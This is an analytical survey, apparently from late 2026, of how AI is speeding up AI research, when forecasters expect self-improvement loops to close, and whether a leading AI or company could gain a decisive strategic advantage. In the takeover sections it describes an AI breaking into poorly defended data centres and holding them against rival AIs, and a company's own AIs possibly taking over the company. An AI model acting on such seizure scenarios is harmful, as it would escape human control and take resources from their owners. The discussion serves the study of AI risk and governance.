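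METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the removed parts include the analysis of bottlenecks.

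In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out in three steps that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Overall ability comes from better methods and larger training runs together. If larger runs do not speed up, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
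2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and can replace each other as in the ρ = 0 row, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase may be about ten times.

The second step is sensitive to ρ. If ρ is −0.4, tripling the pace would take 22 times as much labour instead of nine times. But Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

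Cotra compares the effect to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher gets ten days of work done for every day outside. This is a gain in serial speed, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it however many people it hired.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March, the median estimate among 130 of the company's researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having the staff do everything four times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30% this year, well below METR's estimate.

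Counts of code are worse evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, though the company says this overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that AI had probably still made researchers more than twice as productive. In the third quarter, Anthropic put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. Nothing in the index suggests that research sped up nearly as much between the two quarters.

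Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the most important criticism of METR's 80%. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour and computing both grow fourfold, progress is four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra computing multiplies that by 1.9. Counted this way, AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic falls below half. METR's finding does not address this, because it concerns the computing used to train finished models, which is separate from the computing used to test ideas.

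Davidson's software loop has to work on a fixed stock of chips. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's acceleration depends partly on purchases of computing that it can't repeat indefinitely, so it is weaker evidence about whether r is above one. This holds even if AI deserves some credit for the extra computing because the company would have had less use for it without AI.

The effect also depends on whether AI speeds up research once or keeps speeding it up. If AI doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving researchers' productivity, progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. METR measured one increase in pace, and we will need later measurements to know whether the next increase comes sooner.

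### Longer tasks and better experiments

METR also tests public models, which outsiders can check more easily. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. At that pace, the longest time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about seven working weeks.

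A computer can check the answers to these tasks. When METR added tasks that require more judgement, the models did worse. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same division, as the three measures on which progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics. If AI-driven research improves AI only at checkable work, progress could slow when the remaining problem is deciding what to work on.

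One part of that judgement is choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt was limited to one H100 chip, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions with the same coding AI, and their best attempt on each problem set the standard.

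Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty range for the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so these savings shorten the wait for a result, which doubling the number of chips would not have done. TasteVal therefore measures something close to the advantage assumed in Luuk's simulation.

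The final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If a problem gets steadily harder, a model can reach the expert's best result in half the time and then improve on it only slightly. This slower growth looks more like Bostrom's rising difficulty than a runaway loop. The problems also give quick, clear feedback, which makes them easier than much real research. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert, so a company could afford many more attempts by the model.

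People may still be better than AI at choosing which problems to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The test measures agreement with human taste, so it would also give a lower score to a model whose taste was better, but nothing suggests that Fable 5's taste was better.

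Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

### When forecasters expect the loop to close

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All of the update's authors now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast shares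 the weaknesses of such estimates.

A single measurement can change a forecast of this kind substantially. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an earlier version of the group's model. This raised the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway loop from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the exercise naive because it assumes that a trend from eight small problems will continue and also applies to research at the largest scale.

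A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 2047. These dates are for a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they assume that this will happen this century.

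An AI could replace the best AI researchers long before it could outdo most lawyers, therapists and headteachers, so the two sets of dates are partly compatible. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's. They expect automated research to produce the remaining abilities quickly, while the panel's dates allow for the possibility that this takes decades. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical proofs, and its members might give earlier dates now.

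### Machines that build machines

The software loop makes AI more capable, but by itself it produces no factories or medicines. A second loop would produce them if robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories that robots need. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast this loop could run in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought. They think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Fully automated factories using today's physical technology might then copy themselves about once a year. Much later, machines built at the molecular scale might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

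Starting from a million robots, ten doublings make about a billion. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or six and a half if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Both are far slower than the software loop could be, because factories can't be built and run without concrete, machine parts and electricity, which take time to supply. If new power stations take three years to build, robots that could otherwise copy themselves in a year will not double every year.

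The industrial loop would also ease the software loop's shortage of chips, since automated factories could make more of them. AI research on a fixed number of chips might slow down after a few rounds, then speed up again once new chips arrived in large numbers. Until factories can build chip-making equipment without people, the number of chips will depend on existing suppliers.

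## What kind of order would form, and could the first AGI set it?

The adjustment model assumes that the world could settle into only one arrangement, but often several are possible. For example, a country can settle on driving on the left or on the right. The argument from disequilibrium concerns how soon a new order would form after an AGI arrived, and it does not establish who would run that order.

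A single AI, or the group that controls it, might get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, a lead called a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, defines it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". A group with this advantage would not have to use it that way. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo suggests that a group with a well-behaved AI might choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

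Several powers might instead have AIs of similar strength and bargain, trade or fight with each other. Or existing governments, courts and companies might absorb AGI, as they absorbed electricity.

If a government absorbed the leading AI company, the result could still be domination. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects an online argument from 2008, the guest contributor Carl Shulman very much doubts that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a technology with a private company. A government that nationalised it would be an existing institution with a new and perhaps decisive advantage. The United States would be better placed to do this than any other country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, and about 10% to China.

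### Why early moves could matter more

Hanson lists conditions under which the best competitor ends up far ahead of the rest. One is that a resource is worth much more than what it takes to seize and defend it. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that takes over poorly protected computers on the internet and then protects them against other AIs.

Suppose there are 100 such data centres, and each costs $1 million to break into, or $10 million once an AI is defending it. The first AI to arrive can take all of them for $100 million. An equally able AI that arrives a week later would have to spend $1 billion to take them from the first. If the law against break-ins worked, both AIs would have to rent the chips at the market price, and arriving a week earlier would make very little difference. So moving early matters most where nobody has agreed on the rules or nobody can enforce them.

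The kind of order that forms also depends on what people expect. Hanson calls total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. Two companies might both prefer to trade, but if each expects the other to seize whatever it can, each has a reason to seize things first.

An order that forms quickly may not last, because the next new ability could upset it just as the AGI upset the old order. An arrangement is locked in when it has become very hard to change. This can happen when nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. For example, Spain lost its empire on the American mainland in the 1820s, but most people there still speak Spanish. Otherwise, lock-in requires whoever benefits from the arrangement to control who gets the next ability.

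AI could make that second kind of control more durable. Human rulers die, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Shulman, discussing computer copies of human minds, imagined a state that ensured all its copies were loyal and had them watch each other. An AGI's owner could do much the same if they could reliably choose its goals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

An order could become locked in even without a dictator. Forethought warns that people may have to decide in quick succession who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings have. A careless early decision could last because those who gained from it would have more resources to defend it.

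### What a three-month lead is worth

If an AI does research ten times as fast as people, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of human work. But by Amdahl's law, the lead is worth less if thinking takes up only part of the research time.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up | Human-speed progress in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 16 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 months |
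| 10% | 1.1 | 3.3 months |

The same lead could be worth more than two years in software and almost nothing extra in building power stations.

Rivals speed up as well. Suppose two companies work at human speed, one three months behind the other, and the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast. The rival builds an equally good AI three months later. By then the leader has done 30 months of human-speed work, so its lead measured in work has grown tenfold. Its lead on the calendar is still three months, because the rival can now do the same work in three months.

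The leader therefore has three months to do something its rival can't undo after catching up. In that time it could break into a lot of computers, but it could hardly build an army of robots unless the factories already existed.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found

In 2019, Kokotajlo thought a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner, even though one might expect rivals to stay just behind the leader. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

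Kokotajlo concluded from military history that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage over the whole world of 1910 equivalent to about 400 chess rating points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 90% of the time. He also noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead needed for such a conquest shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

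A company could use everyone's published ideas and keep its own ideas secret, so it could get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, since humans would still do the leaking and spying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew his central argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and both companies gain 100 ideas a year, mostly from published work, so the first is a year ahead. Published research then becomes ten times as fast, and both gain about 1,000 ideas a year. The first company's lead grows to 150 secret ideas, but its rival could now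 catch up in about eight weeks.

This lead is far too small by Kokotajlo's own standard. A 30-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new one both amount to 3,000 ideas, while the company's lead is 150.

He compares the two companies to cars joining a motorway. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars. The more of their speed comes from the wind, the more the gap in seconds shrinks.

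The result depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has measured that share for any company today. It would rise if a company's own AIs did more of its research and the company stopped publishing the results. Theft would reduce the leader's advantage, because someone who steals a finished model benefits from the research without having to understand it.

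Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company using AI to help it take over the American government through lobbying and activism, rather than going to war with it. By then, the company's own AIs would quite possibly have taken over the company.

### Whether the gains would spread

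Hanson has argued since the 1990s that no small group is likely to pull away from everybody else. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he writes that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and he doubts that they will give it up any time soon. A company with a brilliant AI would still need customers, and it would still need chips and electricity from other people. Its suppliers would share in its gains, and its rivals would copy what they could.

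Hanson's main historical case in his debate with Yudkowsky is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. If improving the tools that improve tools were enough for world domination, this team was well placed to achieve it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

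He also notes that the ancestors of today's life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, whereas the transitions to farming and industry left much smaller differences between winners and losers. He thinks the differences were smaller mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily.

Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the technology, and described three cases. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, compound growth lets a leader who keeps secrets pull ahead, but sharing would prevent this. In the third, a single discovery is so powerful that its owner can take over no matter how much everyone shared before. He put AI in the third case. Hanson answered that anyone who claims AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and he had not yet seen one.

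The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have models of similar ability, buy chips from the same suppliers, and often reach the same result within weeks of each other. But Engelbart is a less reassuring precedent than he was in 2008. His tools helped people think, but people still had to supply every insight. AI now does some of the research itself, and a company that can run a million AI workers has its own large community of builders.

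Even if many organisations share the gains from AI, those gains might not reach humans. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* supposes that Hanson is right and that AI spreads peacefully through many organisations. Keeping people alive would then gradually become less profitable than using the same resources for other things. Hanson answers that people could live well on what they own, as long as property rights hold. The post points out that farmers displaced nomads by force, so a world of many competing AI powers may be no safer for people than a world with one.

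### How far ahead the leaders are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of AI ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

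Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity, where a lead could matter most. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on these tests before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated computer networks, which suggests a lag of about five months.

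By Kokotajlo's original calculation, a 93-day lead would be worth 2.5 years of the Industrial Revolution if progress were ten times as fast, and 25 years if it were 100 times as fast. A lead of six and a half months would be worth about five years at the slower rate and 54 at the faster. Only the 54-year figure passes his 30-year standard, and the flaw he found suggests that the lag would shrink as progress sped up. Present leads would therefore be decisive only if research became enormously faster and stayed mostly secret.

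Unreleased models could make these figures too low. If the leader had used its best model for three months before anyone else saw it, a measured lag of three months would really be six. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Companies that release open weights may also have better private models.

Whoever copies a model still needs data centres to run it. If two countries had the same AI but one had seven times as many chips, that country could run about seven times as many copies.

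A model that is months behind can still do a lot of damage. In a test by Epoch AI that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied repairs that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to control everyone else would have to deal with many people who had tools like this.

### Whether people could decide in time

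Laws and treaties take about as long as they did before AI. Suppose a law needs 18 months to pass and take effect. If technology moves ten times as fast as usual, it makes 15 years' worth of progress in that time, and the law may cover systems that nobody uses any more.

Forethought illustrates the problem by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options, but a legislature would still have to meet, argue and vote.

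Some decisions therefore have to come before the takeoff. Governments can spread data centres and chip suppliers across several democratic countries while no company or country is far enough ahead to refuse. One with a decisive advantage would have much less reason to agree.

The other way to gain time is to slow AI down. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the large first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

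The effect on danger may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic held back one training run but continued other research, so its staff and AIs can keep finding better methods to use when the run starts. If better methods account for most of the growth in ability, as Kaplan says, starting late loses little progress. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may have lost much less than six weeks of its lead.

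A shorter delay could do more if it interrupted the loop in which each model helps to build the next one. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group's median estimates for that are delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All the estimates come from a single forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact number of days.

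None of these delays would give a parliament long to act, but a few months could be enough to test a model properly or apply existing rules. Like a trading halt, a delay works best when it covers everyone, because a company that waits alone for longer than its lead loses that lead to someone else.

That limit is behind the main disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. His group's plan, *AI 2040*, would have both countries make their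 AI research very open to each other, as Kokotajlo discussed with the law and national security publication Lawfare. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.
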